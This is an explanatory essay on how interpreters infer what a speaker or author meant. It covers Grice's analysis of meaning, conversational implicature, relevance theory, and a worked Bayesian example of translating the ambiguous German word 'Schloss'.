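# How interpreters decide what an agent meant: context, coherence and the limits of deductive confirmation

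## Meaning, intention and evidence

Interpretation is deciding what an agent meant by a remark, passage, gesture or act. Translators, judges and historians do it professionally, and everyone does it in conversation, mostly without noticing. It is necessary because many sentences can carry more than one message and many acts can serve more than one purpose. A *reading* is a hypothesis about what somebody meant or was trying to do. Interpreters choose among readings using whatever evidence they have, so the subject belongs partly to the philosophy of language and partly to the theory of evidence.

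*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) discusses the sentence "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the luggage space at the back of a car. Suppose that a guest, Sita, says this to her host in the hallway of a London house, with wellingtons by the door and a half-unloaded car outside. The host goes out to the car. He has probably chosen the right reading, but her words fit both, and he cannot inspect what she had in mind. The rest of his evidence is *context*, which is everything outside the disputed word or act that bears on its reading. Here it includes her accent, the car and the bags they were carrying in a minute ago. What entitles him to infer what Sita meant from facts like these?

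### Natural and nonnatural meaning

An answer needs some account of what it is to mean something, and the verb "mean" covers two different relations. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated them by comparing spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus's bell that mean the bus is full. Nobody can consistently say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. But if the conductor rings three times by mistake on a half-empty bus, the rings still mean that the bus is full. Somebody also meant something by the rings, or at least should have, while nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the first relation *natural* meaning and the second *nonnatural*.

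What a remark means nonnaturally can be false. Another of Grice's examples is the remark that Smith couldn't get on without his "trouble and strife", rhyming slang for "wife". The remark meant that Smith found his wife indispensable, even if he had in fact deserted her seven years before. A hearer who knew about the desertion could not reject that reading merely because it made the remark false.

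### Grice's analysis

One older theory, which Grice took from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, explained nonnatural meaning by cause and effect. On this theory, a sign means what it tends to make audiences think, given their conditioning in its use. Grice objected that this counts too much as meaning. A man who puts on a tail coat makes onlookers think he is going to a dance, but he does not tell them so. Hearing that Jones is an athlete tends to make people believe that Jones is tall, but being tall is not part of what "athlete" means. The theory also covers only a sign's standard meaning, and not what a speaker means by it on one occasion, which may be different.

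Grice therefore began with what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. He first considered the idea that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief in somebody. But a murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to form a belief without telling him anything. So Grice added that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. These conditions are still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this. Grice thought that openly letting her know this was different from telling her.

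Grice drew the missing condition from a pair of cases. In one, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. In the other, he shows Mr X a drawing he has made of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises anyone's intention. But unless Mr X takes the man to be informing him of something, the drawing is only a doodle to him. Grice concluded that the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph, because Mr X's recognition of the intention helps produce his belief only in the case of the drawing.

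In the three-part form found in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, the speaker intends:

1. that the utterance bring the audience to believe that *p*;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that this recognition be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

"Utterance" here includes gestures and drawings as well as speech, and when the speaker gives an order, the intended effect is an action. The word "reason" excludes cases in which recognising the intention merely causes the effect. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is intended to make him blush. The recognition causes the blush but gives him no reason to blush, so Grice did not think that the grunt meant anything.

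Under the third condition, a hearer gets the message by working out the speaker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a motorist stopped at night when an oncoming driver flashes her headlights. He asks why she did it, supposes that she wants him to believe his lights are off, judges that she would hardly want that unless they were off, and so comes to believe it.

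Some philosophers object that the analysis demands too much. A student who tells an examiner the date of the Battle of Waterloo is not trying to make the examiner believe it, and somebody who holds up a rose to remind a friend that a woman's name is Rose may not care whether the friend recognises the intention. The verdict on the photograph is also open to doubt. Other philosophers object that the analysis demands too little, and they have devised cases of layered deception that meet all three conditions without being communication. In one, an employee playing bridge against his boss gives a smile that is almost, but not quite, a spontaneous smile of pleasure, hoping that the boss will detect the imitation and work out that the employee has a good hand. One of the amendments Grice made in response was that a speaker who states something need intend only that the audience think the speaker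 believes it, which resolves the examination case.

In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, Michael Devitt (2020) argues that meaning something does not require an intention toward an audience. People mean things when they make notes or talk to themselves, and he finds it incredible that every utterance involves thoughts about what a hearer will think about the speaker's thoughts. On his view, a speaker means that *p* simply by expressing the thought that *p*. He seems right about the notes, at least, since the usual reply, that the writer is addressing a future self, seems ad hoc. But the dispute matters little for Sita's host, who is trying to identify a state of her mind that he cannot observe, whether she meant the car because of an intention directed at him or because of the thought she was expressing.

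### Speaker's meaning and word meaning

*Speaker's meaning* is what a person intends to convey by an utterance on a particular occasion. *Word meaning* is what the words conventionally mean in a language. The two often differ. "Can you pass the salt?" is conventionally a question about ability, but a person who asks it at dinner wants the salt. Speaker's meaning can also be conveyed without words. In an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, a woman who is asked how she is feeling responds by taking a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag.

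Grice held that speaker's meaning is more basic than sentence meaning, and that a sentence means what its users standardly mean by it. This seems to reverse the real order, because speakers rely on what sentences already mean to communicate. Griceans reply that if Anne says "I know where the keys are", her intention determines what she meant, and the sentence's established meaning lets her hearer recognise that intention. A harder problem is that a language contains infinitely many sentences that nobody has ever uttered, so nobody standardly means anything by them. The natural solution is to derive their meanings from the meanings of words, but nobody has yet worked out in detail how speakers' intentions would give words their meanings.

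An interpreter can leave that debate open. He only needs to know how conventions help a hearer. They supply candidate meanings, two in the case of "boot". They are also evidence, since someone who uses a word among people who share its convention probably intends a conventional meaning. But conventions alone do not settle which of the two meanings Sita intended.

### What fixes a meaning and what is evidence for it

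The reply about Anne's keys relies on a distinction between what makes it the case that a speaker meant one thing and not another, and how a hearer finds out what the speaker meant. In *Overlooking Conventions*, Devitt (2021) accuses much of the literature on language use of confusing the two, and he partly blames the word "determine". An intention may determine what Sita meant in the sense of making it so, whereas the half-unloaded car determines it only in the sense of helping somebody work it out. Similarly, a child's spots help a doctor recognise measles, but the infection is what makes the illness measles.

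If the two questions are distinct, good reasoning does not guarantee a correct result. Devitt points out that a hearer might do everything right and still misunderstand. A careless hearer can also guess correctly. Whether Sita's host was entitled to his reading is therefore a separate question from whether it was true.

Context may sometimes be more than evidence of what a speaker means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that in Toronto, among Canadians, Sita could not use their sentence to refer to the storage space of a car, because she would have no grounds for expecting anyone to recognise that intention. If so, her surroundings restrict what she can mean as well as what others may conclude. Devitt rejects such restrictions. He thinks that poor prospects make an intention less likely but not impossible, since a shipwrecked swimmer may intend to reach the shore while believing that she will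 not make it. On his view, a stubborn Sita could still mean the car's storage space in Toronto, and be hopelessly misunderstood. The swimmer is a good counterexample to the general claim that people can intend only what they expect to achieve, but a speaker with nothing at stake has little reason to try something she expects to fail at.

The case for relying on rules and settings is stronger when the question is what act a speaker performed. A poker player who says "check" when he intended to bet has still checked. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with recorded words*, asks which context fixes the force of a written or recorded utterance, such as whether it counts as an order or a promise, and explicitly separates this role of context from its role as evidence. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that words can have meaning without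 an intention behind them, and that even people sometimes produce language that departs from what they have in mind.

These cases concern what words mean or what act they perform, and a defender of intentions can accept them all and still insist that the speaker's intention determines what the *speaker* meant. Donald Davidson disagreed more fundamentally, holding that observable behaviour entirely determines meaning. The intention is the leading candidate for what fixes speaker's meaning, but this is disputed. On any of these views, though, the few facts that a particular hearer has noticed do not make his reading true.

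### Entailment, and support that falls short of it

How strong, then, is the link between those facts and the reading? The strongest link there could be is *entailment*. One statement entails another when it is impossible for the first to be true while the second is false. Grice's first test for natural meaning relies on this relation: that the spots meant measles entails that the patient had measles. An argument is *deductively valid* when its premises, taken together, entail its conclusion. Validity concerns only the connection, so a valid argument can have false premises, as this one does:

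- Everyone who says "boot" in London means part of a car.
- Sita said "boot" in London.
- Therefore Sita meant part of a car.

If we add the premise that Sita was pointing at a muddy wellington, the conclusion still follows. No added premise could change that, because it could only rule out some of the situations in which the original premises are all true, and the conclusion is true in every one of those. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. The wellington is a reason to reject the first premise, and anyone who rejects it loses their grounds for the conclusion, but the inference remains valid.

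The host instead relied on an accent, a car and a job half done, which made one reading more probable than the other. He could have been right about all three and Sita could still have meant the wellington. Support of this kind comes in degrees. An open car door would have added a little, and a glance from Sita towards the drive rather more. New information can also take the support away. If Sita goes on, "I think it's a spider", and holds a wellington at arm's length, the host should change his mind, even though everything he had noticed is still true.

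The same contrast appears within a single remark. A driver who is low on petrol and hears that there is a station around the corner will infer that it is open. The speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding that he doesn't know whether the station is open, but he would contradict himself if he added that there is no station there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes how the hearer works out an unspoken message as an inference to the best explanation, not a deductively valid one.

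One can always make the host's reasoning valid by adding the premise that anyone with that accent, beside that car, in the middle of that job, means the car. But this only moves the doubt from the inference to the premise, which is false as a universal rule and which the host did not need to believe. Entailment might still run the other way, from the reading to the evidence, as the deductive account of confirmation requires.

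### Actions

Acts without words raise similar questions about intention. Grice contrasted a policeman who stops a car by waving with one who stops it by standing in its way. Only the first means anything by his act, in the nonnatural sense, but a driver who wonders what the second is up to has the same sort of problem as Sita's host. The driver can see the act, but it could serve several purposes, some of which fit the surroundings better than others. Grice closed his paper by arguing that we judge linguistic and nonlinguistic intentions by much the same criteria. We presume that speakers intend what their words normally convey and that agents intend the normal consequences of their acts, and when in doubt about either, we turn to context. Even a declared plan doesn't prove what someone intends by an act, since a man can plan to throw a letter in the dustbin and absent-mindedly take it to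 the post.

The detective with the handkerchief is also an interpreter, but his task is harder than that of Sita's host because the person whose purpose he has to discover wants it hidden. The owner may have dropped the handkerchief as he fled, or somebody else may have put it there. Its presence entails neither explanation. If the detective learns that the owner reported it stolen a week earlier, the second explanation becomes more likely, although he does not have to change anything in his notes.

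## Grice on relevance to what a person is saying and doing

Grice described the evidence that interpreters such as Sita's host rely on in only about a page at the end of *Meaning*, and he remarked that it was all very obvious. He wanted to use the word "intention" without supposing that complicated mental events accompany everything people say, so he described how we ordinarily find out what somebody intends, without trying to build a theory of evidence.

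### The criteria in *Meaning*

If a speaker has announced beforehand how he will use an expression, that is fairly strong evidence that he means it that way, but he may still slip back into the familiar use. For example, a logic lecturer might say that by "argument" she will mean only premises and a conclusion, then half an hour later mention an argument she had with a bus driver. Her announcement doesn't settle what she meant, because that depends on her intention when she spoke, and the plan is only evidence of that intention. Similarly, a man might plan to throw a letter away but absent-mindedly post it. Grice thought that, on realising what he had done, the man might say either that he hadn't intended to do this at all or that he supposed he must have been intending to.

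People seldom announce what they intend their words to mean, so interpreters usually start by assuming the normal use. They need a good reason to decide that a speaker has departed from it, for instance that he never knew the normal use or had forgotten it. But this assumption doesn't settle the meaning when a word has two normal uses, as "boot" does in London.

When it is unclear which of several things a speaker means, Grice says we ask which would be relevant to the other things he is saying or doing, or which would fit some purpose he obviously has. For example, a man shouting for a "pump" at a fire is very unlikely to want a tyre pump. Grice thought there were obvious parallels with wordless acts. If a man has just put a cigarette in his mouth and then puts his hand in his pocket, we take him to be looking for a light, though he could be reaching for his keys. If he is running away from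 a bull, we explain this by his obvious wish to avoid injury.

We can also ask the speaker afterwards what he meant. Usually he answers from memory, but Grice noted that a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work may instead be deciding how to take it. Grice could find no nonlinguistic parallel and thought the case too special to matter. It matters more to people who interpret texts, because such an answer shows what the philosopher will now stand by and may be poor evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote.

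Grice concluded from the similarity of these criteria that linguistic and nonlinguistic intentions must themselves be very similar. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, point out at least one difference in how we detect them. To discover why somebody did something, we normally look at the effects of his act, ask which of them he could have foreseen and wanted, and suppose that he intended those. Running, for example, visibly puts some distance between the man and the bull. But a shout of "Pump!" normally brings the right pump only after somebody has understood it, so the hearer can't work back from the effect. Hearers do have the advantage that speakers want to be understood and choose their words accordingly, whereas the man with his hand in his pocket isn't trying to help anyone work out what he is doing.

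### Relevance to the talk and relevance to a goal

In Grice's example of a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire, all the evidence supports the same reading of the word. But relevance to what someone has been saying differs from relevance to what he is trying to achieve, and the two can favour different readings.

Suppose Ravi and his sister Mina have cycled to a lake and taken out an old dinghy. The bag at her feet holds a bicycle pump and a small hand pump for clearing water out of the boat. While Ravi is telling her about a puncture he mended that morning, water starts to come up through the floorboards, and he says, "Pass me the pump." Their conversation about bicycles suggests he means the bicycle pump, but he obviously wants to clear the water out, so Mina should pass him the other one.

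The conversation is sometimes a better guide to what a speaker means than his goal is. Suppose instead that Mina asks Ravi, while he is bailing with a mug, what he had to borrow from the neighbours to mend the puncture, and he says, "The pump." He now means the bicycle pump, although the boat is sinking just as fast. A request is usually a step in what the speaker is doing, whereas an answer is a step in the conversation, so part of Mina's task is to recognise whether she has heard a request or an answer.

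All relevance may be relevance to a goal, since answering a question serves a purpose too. Even then, Ravi has two goals, staying afloat and telling his sister about the puncture, and she still has to decide which of them his words serve.

In *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding*, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs draws a related distinction between an *informational* account of an utterance, which explains the situation it describes, and an *intentional* account, which explains why the speaker chose to convey it. Suppose one parent in a playground remarks that another's son is acting up, and the boy's mother replies, "Boys will be boys." If we consider only the content, the literal reading is best, because it is trivially true and requires no assumptions. But it doesn't explain why she spoke. If she wants to show that the misbehaviour isn't her fault, she has a reason to convey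 that boys inevitably misbehave. Hobbs therefore puts the informational account inside the intentional one. A good interpretation has to explain both the content of the remark and why the speaker made it, so a reading that is worse as an account of the content alone can be better overall.

### The cooperative principle

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, brought talk and goals together by treating conversation as an activity with purposes of its own. His *cooperative principle* tells speakers to contribute what the accepted purpose or direction of the exchange requires at that stage. Under it he listed more specific maxims in four categories:

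- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to make your contribution true, and don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice saw talking as a special case of purposeful behaviour, and he gave each category of maxim a counterpart outside conversation. For relation, he imagined mixing the ingredients for a cake. He would not expect his helper to hand him a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be useful later.

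Grice used the maxims to explain how speakers convey more than they say. Suppose A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he is doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that he hasn't been to prison yet. B has not said that the friend is dishonest, but A may well gather that B thinks he could be. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an *implicature*. He accepted that hearers may grasp a conversational implicature intuitively, but insisted that it must also be possible to work it out by argument.

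The general pattern of that argument is easiest to follow in the case of the driver who needs petrol. In Grice's version, A is standing beside a car that obviously won't move, and says that he is out of petrol. B says, "There is a garage round the corner." A can reason as follows:

1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. There is no reason to suppose that B is not observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle.
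3. B could not be observing them unless he thought that the garage was, or might be, open and had petrol to sell.
4. B knows that I can see that this supposition is required.
5. B has done nothing to stop me from thinking that the garage may be open and have petrol.
6. So B intends me to think this, or is at least willing to let me think it, and has therefore implicated it.

This is not a deduction. The second step establishes only that A has no reason to doubt B's cooperation, but B may be uncooperative without showing it. For example, he may be a bored teenager who knows that the garage closed last year. The third step is too strong, because B's remark would also be relevant if he thought that the pumps were shut but that the owner lived upstairs and might lend A a can of petrol, or that A could phone for help from there. The last step also goes wrong, since people often fail to prevent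 a conclusion because it never occurred to them that anyone would draw it.

We could repair the argument by assuming that B is being relevant and that only the prospect of petrol for sale would make his remark relevant. It would then follow that B thinks there may be petrol for sale. But we would have to defend those assumptions, and it still wouldn't follow that B meant to convey what he thinks. It also wouldn't follow that there is any petrol, though the argument doesn't need to show that. As Kent Bach explains in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, to understand a speaker, a hearer has to work out what the speaker means but doesn't have to conclude that it is true.

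### Relevance theory

The third step relies on a notion of relevance that Grice never defined. He admitted that the maxim "Be relevant" raised problems he found exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how people can legitimately change the subject. Sperber and Wilson complain that appeals to the maxim are "dressed-up appeals to intuition". In one of their examples, Peter offers Mary coffee and she says that coffee would keep her awake. If he knows that she doesn't want to stay awake, he can infer that she doesn't want any coffee. He also knows that her eyes are open when she is awake, so he can equally infer that coffee would keep her eyes open. Everyone agrees that only the first conclusion makes her answer relevant, but Sperber and Wilson want to know why.

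Their own theory, *relevance theory*, defines relevance by the *cognitive effects* of information and the mental effort it takes to process. Cognitive effects are worthwhile changes in what a person believes. New information may strengthen an existing belief or lead the person to give one up. It may also have a *contextual implication*, a conclusion that follows from the new information together with what the person already believes, but from neither alone. For example, somebody who sees her train pull in and knows the timetable can conclude that the train is late. Other things being equal, information is more relevant the greater its effects and the less effort the person spends on perceiving, remembering and inferring.

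Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, illustrate this with a guest who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. He could truthfully tell her any of three things:

- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46.

"We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because it has all the same consequences and more. It is also more relevant than the remark with the arithmetic, which is logically equivalent but takes more work to understand.

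Utterances differ from most other sights and sounds because speakers use them to ask openly for attention. A host who happens to notice a guest's empty glass may conclude that he might like a drink, but if he waves it at her, she can conclude that he would like one. According to Wilson and Sperber, anyone who communicates openly encourages the audience to presume that the message is worth the effort of processing, and that it is the most relevant one the communicator is able and willing to produce. This presumption does not depend on cooperation in Grice's sense, since even a liar wants people to think he is worth listening to.

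This presumption implies that the hearer should consider interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stop at the first one that is as relevant as she was entitled to expect. Wilson and Sperber argue that she can stop there because there should never be a second satisfactory interpretation. A speaker who wants to be easy to understand will choose words for which the first satisfactory interpretation is the one she intends. If her words had two satisfactory interpretations, the hearer would have the unnecessary work of choosing between them.

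In one example of an ambiguous word, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and she answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter now wants to know why John hasn't paid, so he expects Mary to be telling him. It occurs to him that forgetting to go to a financial bank can leave a person unable to repay a debt. If Mary means that kind of bank, her words and this assumption together explain why John hasn't paid, so Peter accepts that reading without considering river banks. He also assumes that John would have gone to the bank to withdraw money rather than to rob it.

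Peter's interpretation is partly deductive. The conclusion that John couldn't pay because he forgot to go to the bank has to follow logically from Peter's reading of Mary's words and the assumptions he brings to them, and Peter may have to make both more specific before it does. But he doesn't deduce the reading or the assumptions themselves. He adopts them partly because they would yield the sort of conclusion he was expecting.

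Sperber and Wilson think other writers have overlooked the role of deduction in interpretation. Interpretation can contain deductions even though it is *non-demonstrative* as a whole, meaning that its premises do not guarantee its conclusion. Many people mistakenly infer from its being non-demonstrative that deduction can have little to do with it. Sperber and Wilson go further and suggest that deductive rules are the only logical rules the mind applies spontaneously, and that the rest of everyday inference is "suitably constrained guesswork". One can accept their point about the structure of interpretation without accepting this bold psychological conjecture.

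In the garage example, B's remark and the assumption that any garage nearby will be open and selling petrol together imply that A can buy petrol round the corner. The inference is valid, but A might be wrong to make the assumption, or wrong to think that B wanted him to make it. Sperber and Wilson also point out that when a conclusion depends on two premises and neither is certain, it has less support than the weaker premise. If A is only fairly sure that the garage is open and only fairly sure that B isn't joking, he should be less sure that both are true than he is of either. Separate evidence can make up for the lost support, for instance if a woman comes round the corner carrying a full petrol can.

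### Does relevance pick out one reading?

Grice's account depends most on the third step of the argument, that the speaker *has to* believe a particular thing to count as cooperating. Wayne Davis calls this the *determinacy* condition, and argues in *Determinacy and calculability* (2010) that hearers can work out implicatures in Grice's way only if it holds. The condition often fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a commentator who says that Iraq was George W. Bush's Vietnam. She might mean that the United States lost, that its reasons for going to war were misguided, or that the war was worth fighting even though it didn't achieve everything. Any of these would be a useful contribution, so cooperation doesn't require her to believe any particular one.

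The same article describes a further problem, *overgeneration*, in which Grice's reasoning yields implicatures that nobody intends. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do. The standard explanation is that she would have made the stronger claim that all athletes smoke if she could, so she must think it false. But "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger than what she said. By the same reasoning she would be denying both of these, yet hearers do not take her to be doing so. The argument seems convincing for "all" only because we already know what people mean by such remarks.

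Grice anticipated part of this. He accepted that the list of things a speaker could have had in mind may be open-ended, and said that what the speaker implicates is then equally indefinite. As the encyclopedia article points out, this gives up determinacy, but that seems harmless in many conversations. A can understand that B thinks the garage is worth a try without ever learning whether B was thinking of petrol for sale or of a helpful owner with a can.

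Other philosophers have tried to rescue the condition. Jennifer Saul and Mitchell Green suggested that it governs what a speaker can *properly* implicate. Davis replied that someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that she ate them all, as an understatement, that she didn't eat them all, or that she isn't sure whether she did. Patrick Rysiew proposed that the speaker need only be *likely* to have the required belief. The hearer would then be using *abduction*, or inference to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Hobbs also treats implicatures this way. Davis objected that a speaker can implicate something even when the available evidence does not make it more likely than the alternatives. That is true, but it is an objection only if the hearer's evidence is supposed to settle what the speaker meant. If the hearer is only using the evidence to infer what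 the speaker meant, we should expect it to be inconclusive sometimes.

Bach replies on Grice's behalf that the speaker's intention fixes what she implicates, and that the maxims are only presumptions that help her hearer find out what it is. He adds that Grice never set out to explain exactly how hearers arrive at their interpretations, a task Bach considers beyond current psychology. If Bach is right, the maxims' failure to generate a unique implicature is no objection to them. But overgeneration remains a problem for the hearer. If the same reasoning leads from "some" to "not several" as readily as to "not all", a hearer who draws only the right conclusion must be relying on something else. Plausibly, she relies on her knowledge of what people usually convey by "some", which is a version of Grice's old presumption of normal usage.

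Sperber and Wilson cannot use Bach's defence so easily, because they do want to explain how hearers reach their interpretations. They accuse Grice's followers of justifying interpretations after the fact, without showing that an equally good case couldn't be made for a different one. Their critics say the same about relevance theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the remark "It will take some money to fund that program", which normally conveys that the programme will be very expensive. Relevance theorists explain that the literal message is too trivial, so the hearer looks for a more informative one. But the interpretation that the programme will cost trillions is more informative still and seems no harder to process. The article also objects that there is no unit for mental effort, and no way of counting cognitive effects, since any remark with one true implication has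 infinitely many.

Wilson and Sperber reply that people can often tell which of two interpretations is more relevant without measuring relevance, just as they can tell which of two bags is heavier without weighing them. This is a fair answer when either effort or effect is roughly equal, as it was with the menu. It is less helpful when one interpretation takes less effort and the other has greater effects. Ravi has been talking about punctures, so the bicycle pump probably comes to Mina's mind first and that reading takes her less effort, but the other reading has more important consequences. She can reach it by deciding that a request for a bicycle pump would not be relevant enough in a sinking boat. But the theory doesn't specify how much relevance is enough, and she can judge that only because she knows what people in sinking boats want.

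Wilson and Sperber also deny that a speaker must always have one definite message. If Mary says that John has a square mind, she may be suggesting that he is rigid in his thinking, that he rarely changes his mind, or that he is a man of principle. They call these suggestions *weak implicatures*. The remark would be pointless if it conveyed nothing of the kind, but no particular suggestion is essential, and the hearer must take some responsibility for those he settles on.

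Mina doesn't have that freedom, because she has to hand over one of the pumps. But she has only two to choose from, and even if Ravi's words could fit the bicycle pump, she only needs to show that he is much more likely to want the other one. If they had been sitting on the shore beside a flat tyre and a dinghy full of rainwater, his request might have fitted both pumps equally well, and she would have had to ask which one he meant.

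## Translating an ambiguous word from what the author says next

A translator usually can't ask the author what a word means, as Mina can ask her brother which pump he wants, but she has the rest of the text. Suppose she is translating a German story into English and reaches the sentence "The *Schloss* was old." A *Schloss* can be a castle or a lock. The noun has the same gender and plural in both meanings, so grammar doesn't help her, and castles and locks can both be old. A translator working into Polish could keep the ambiguity, because the Polish word *zamek* also has both meanings. English has no such word, so she has to choose between "castle" and "lock".

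The story goes on: "The key no longer fitted. From the windows one could see the lake." She will probably favour "lock" when she reads about the key, then change her mind when she reads about the windows. A short calculation shows why both reactions are reasonable.

### Bayes' rule applied to a reading

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells us how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are two readings of *Schloss*, and the evidence is what the author writes next. The translator needs two kinds of number. The *prior probability* of a reading is how probable it is before she sees the new evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if that reading were right. If we write "key" for the author's remark about the key, and read the upright bar as "given", the rule is:

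P(lock | key) = P(key | lock) × P(lock) ÷ P(key)

The last term is the overall probability of the remark, which we get by adding up the ways it could have come about:

P(key) = P(key | lock) × P(lock) + P(key | castle) × P(castle)

The translator wants to know P(lock | key), the probability that the author meant a lock, given that he went on to mention a key that no longer fitted. It is easy to confuse this with P(key | lock), the probability that an author who meant a lock would go on to mention such a key.

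The figures here are illustrative. Suppose old castles turn up in stories somewhat more often than old locks, so the priors are 0.6 for "castle" and 0.4 for "lock". Suppose also that the remark about the key has a likelihood of 0.02 if the author meant a castle and 0.2 if he meant a lock. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.012 for "castle" and 0.08 for "lock". The posterior probability of "lock" is therefore 0.08 ÷ (0.012 + 0.08), or about 0.87.

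These results become the priors for the next sentence. Suppose the remark about the windows has a likelihood of 0.05 if the author meant a castle and 0.0005 if he meant a lock, since locks don't have windows and he hasn't mentioned any other building. The same calculation then raises the probability of "castle" back to about 0.94.

| Reading | At first | Likelihood of the key sentence | After the key | Likelihood of the window sentence | After the windows |
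|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Lock | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.0005 | 0.06 |

The arithmetic is simpler with odds, which start at 3 to 2 in favour of "castle". The sentence about the key is ten times as probable if the author meant a lock, so the odds become 3 to 20. The sentence about the windows is a hundred times as probable if he meant a castle, so they become 300 to 20, or 15 to 1. The order of the sentences doesn't change the result. If the windows had come first, the odds on "castle" would have risen to 150 to 1 and then fallen to 15 to 1, and the translator would probably never have considered "lock".

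Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters, so a sentence can be strong evidence for a reading even if it is improbable on that reading. On these figures, an author who meant a lock would write the key sentence one time in five, and an author who meant a castle would mention the view of the lake one time in twenty. Neither remark follows from either meaning of *Schloss*. Neither rules out a meaning either, because castles have doors with keys and an old lock may belong to a house with a view of the lake.

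A translator who had to hand in her work after the second sentence would have been justified in writing "lock", though the word probably meant "castle". No further sentence could have undone a valid deduction, but she had only good evidence for "lock", which the better evidence that came later could outweigh.

### The independence assumption

When we multiplied the likelihoods, we assumed that the two remarks are *independent given the sense*. This means that once we know what *Schloss* means, learning that the author mentioned the key doesn't change the probability that he will mention the windows. The assumption is only roughly true, because a narrator whose key doesn't fit the castle door is probably standing outside, so he is a little less likely to describe the view from inside.

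The assumption fails badly when an author repeats himself. Suppose the next sentence had been "I couldn't get it to turn." On its own, this would also be much more probable if *Schloss* meant a lock. But we have just read that the key didn't fit, so we should expect it not to turn whichever meaning is right, and multiplying by ten again would count the same evidence twice.

The remedy is to ask how probable each new sentence is given the sense *and* everything the translator has already read. This method is always correct, though the probabilities are harder to estimate, and it can change the result considerably. Suppose the narrator mentioned on the previous page that he had come back to his family's summer house. The windows could then easily belong to the house, and the lock to its front door. If this raises the probability of the window sentence given "lock" from 0.0005 to 0.01, the sentence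 favours "castle" by only five to one. After the same three sentences, the probability of "castle" is then about 0.43, so "lock" remains slightly more probable.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody has a table of these probabilities. The exact wording of almost any sentence is very improbable whatever the author means, so the translator has to consider a sentence "to the effect that the key no longer fitted" and judge how much more she would expect it on one reading than on the other. She relies partly on knowledge of keys and buildings, but she also needs to know how people write. She has to judge how often somebody who has just called a castle old would go on to mention such a key, which is different from how many old castles have keys that no longer fit.

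Grice's question about relevance helps here because a reading that makes the next remark relevant usually makes that remark more probable too. If the author meant a lock, its age explains why the key no longer fits, so he had a reason to mention the key next. If he meant a castle, the key is an odd detail to choose from everything he could have described.

The translator's numbers are guesses, so the precise figure of 0.94 deserves little trust, but the choice between the readings is much less sensitive to error. After the key sentence the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "lock", so "castle" is more probable as long as the window sentence favours it by more than about seven to one. The translator guessed a hundred to one, so she could have overestimated the strength of this evidence more than tenfold and still have been right to choose "castle".

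### Puns and changes of sense

The probabilities of "castle" and "lock" add up to one only because we assumed that the author meant exactly one of them. He might be punning. If the translator gives that possibility a prior of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. Suppose instead that she gives it 0.01 and divides the rest between "castle" and "lock" in the old proportions. An author playing on both senses has reason to mention both a key and windows, so we assume that each sentence has the higher of its two likelihoods if he is punning. After both sentences, the probability of a pun has risen to about 0.14, while "castle" has about 0.81 and "lock" about 0.05. She would need more evidence before she looked for an English pun, but a third hint that the author had both senses in mind might be enough.

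Sometimes the author intends the ambiguity, and a translator who resolves it makes a mistake. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of examples that strong translation models get wrong, includes the Latin oracle *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*. If "never" (*nunquam*) goes with the words after it, the traveller will return and will not die in war, but if it goes with the word before it, he will never return and will die in war. The task is to produce a translation that leaves his fate open, but in most of the models' German translations he returns.

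An author may also switch from one sense of a word to the other. If the next page of the story has a rusty *Schloss* hanging from the castle gate, the translator should interpret the word again. Writers usually keep to one sense within a passage, so her earlier choice of "castle" raises the prior probability of that sense here, but the rust and the gate can easily outweigh it in favor of "lock".

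Occasionally an author announces a new sense for a word, as the logic lecturer did with "argument". In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine language models that a familiar Mandarin noun had a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and then asked for English translations of sentences containing it. The models used the new meaning 86% of the time when the sentence suited it, such as one about ripeness, and 64% of the time when the sentence suited the old meaning, such as one about employment.

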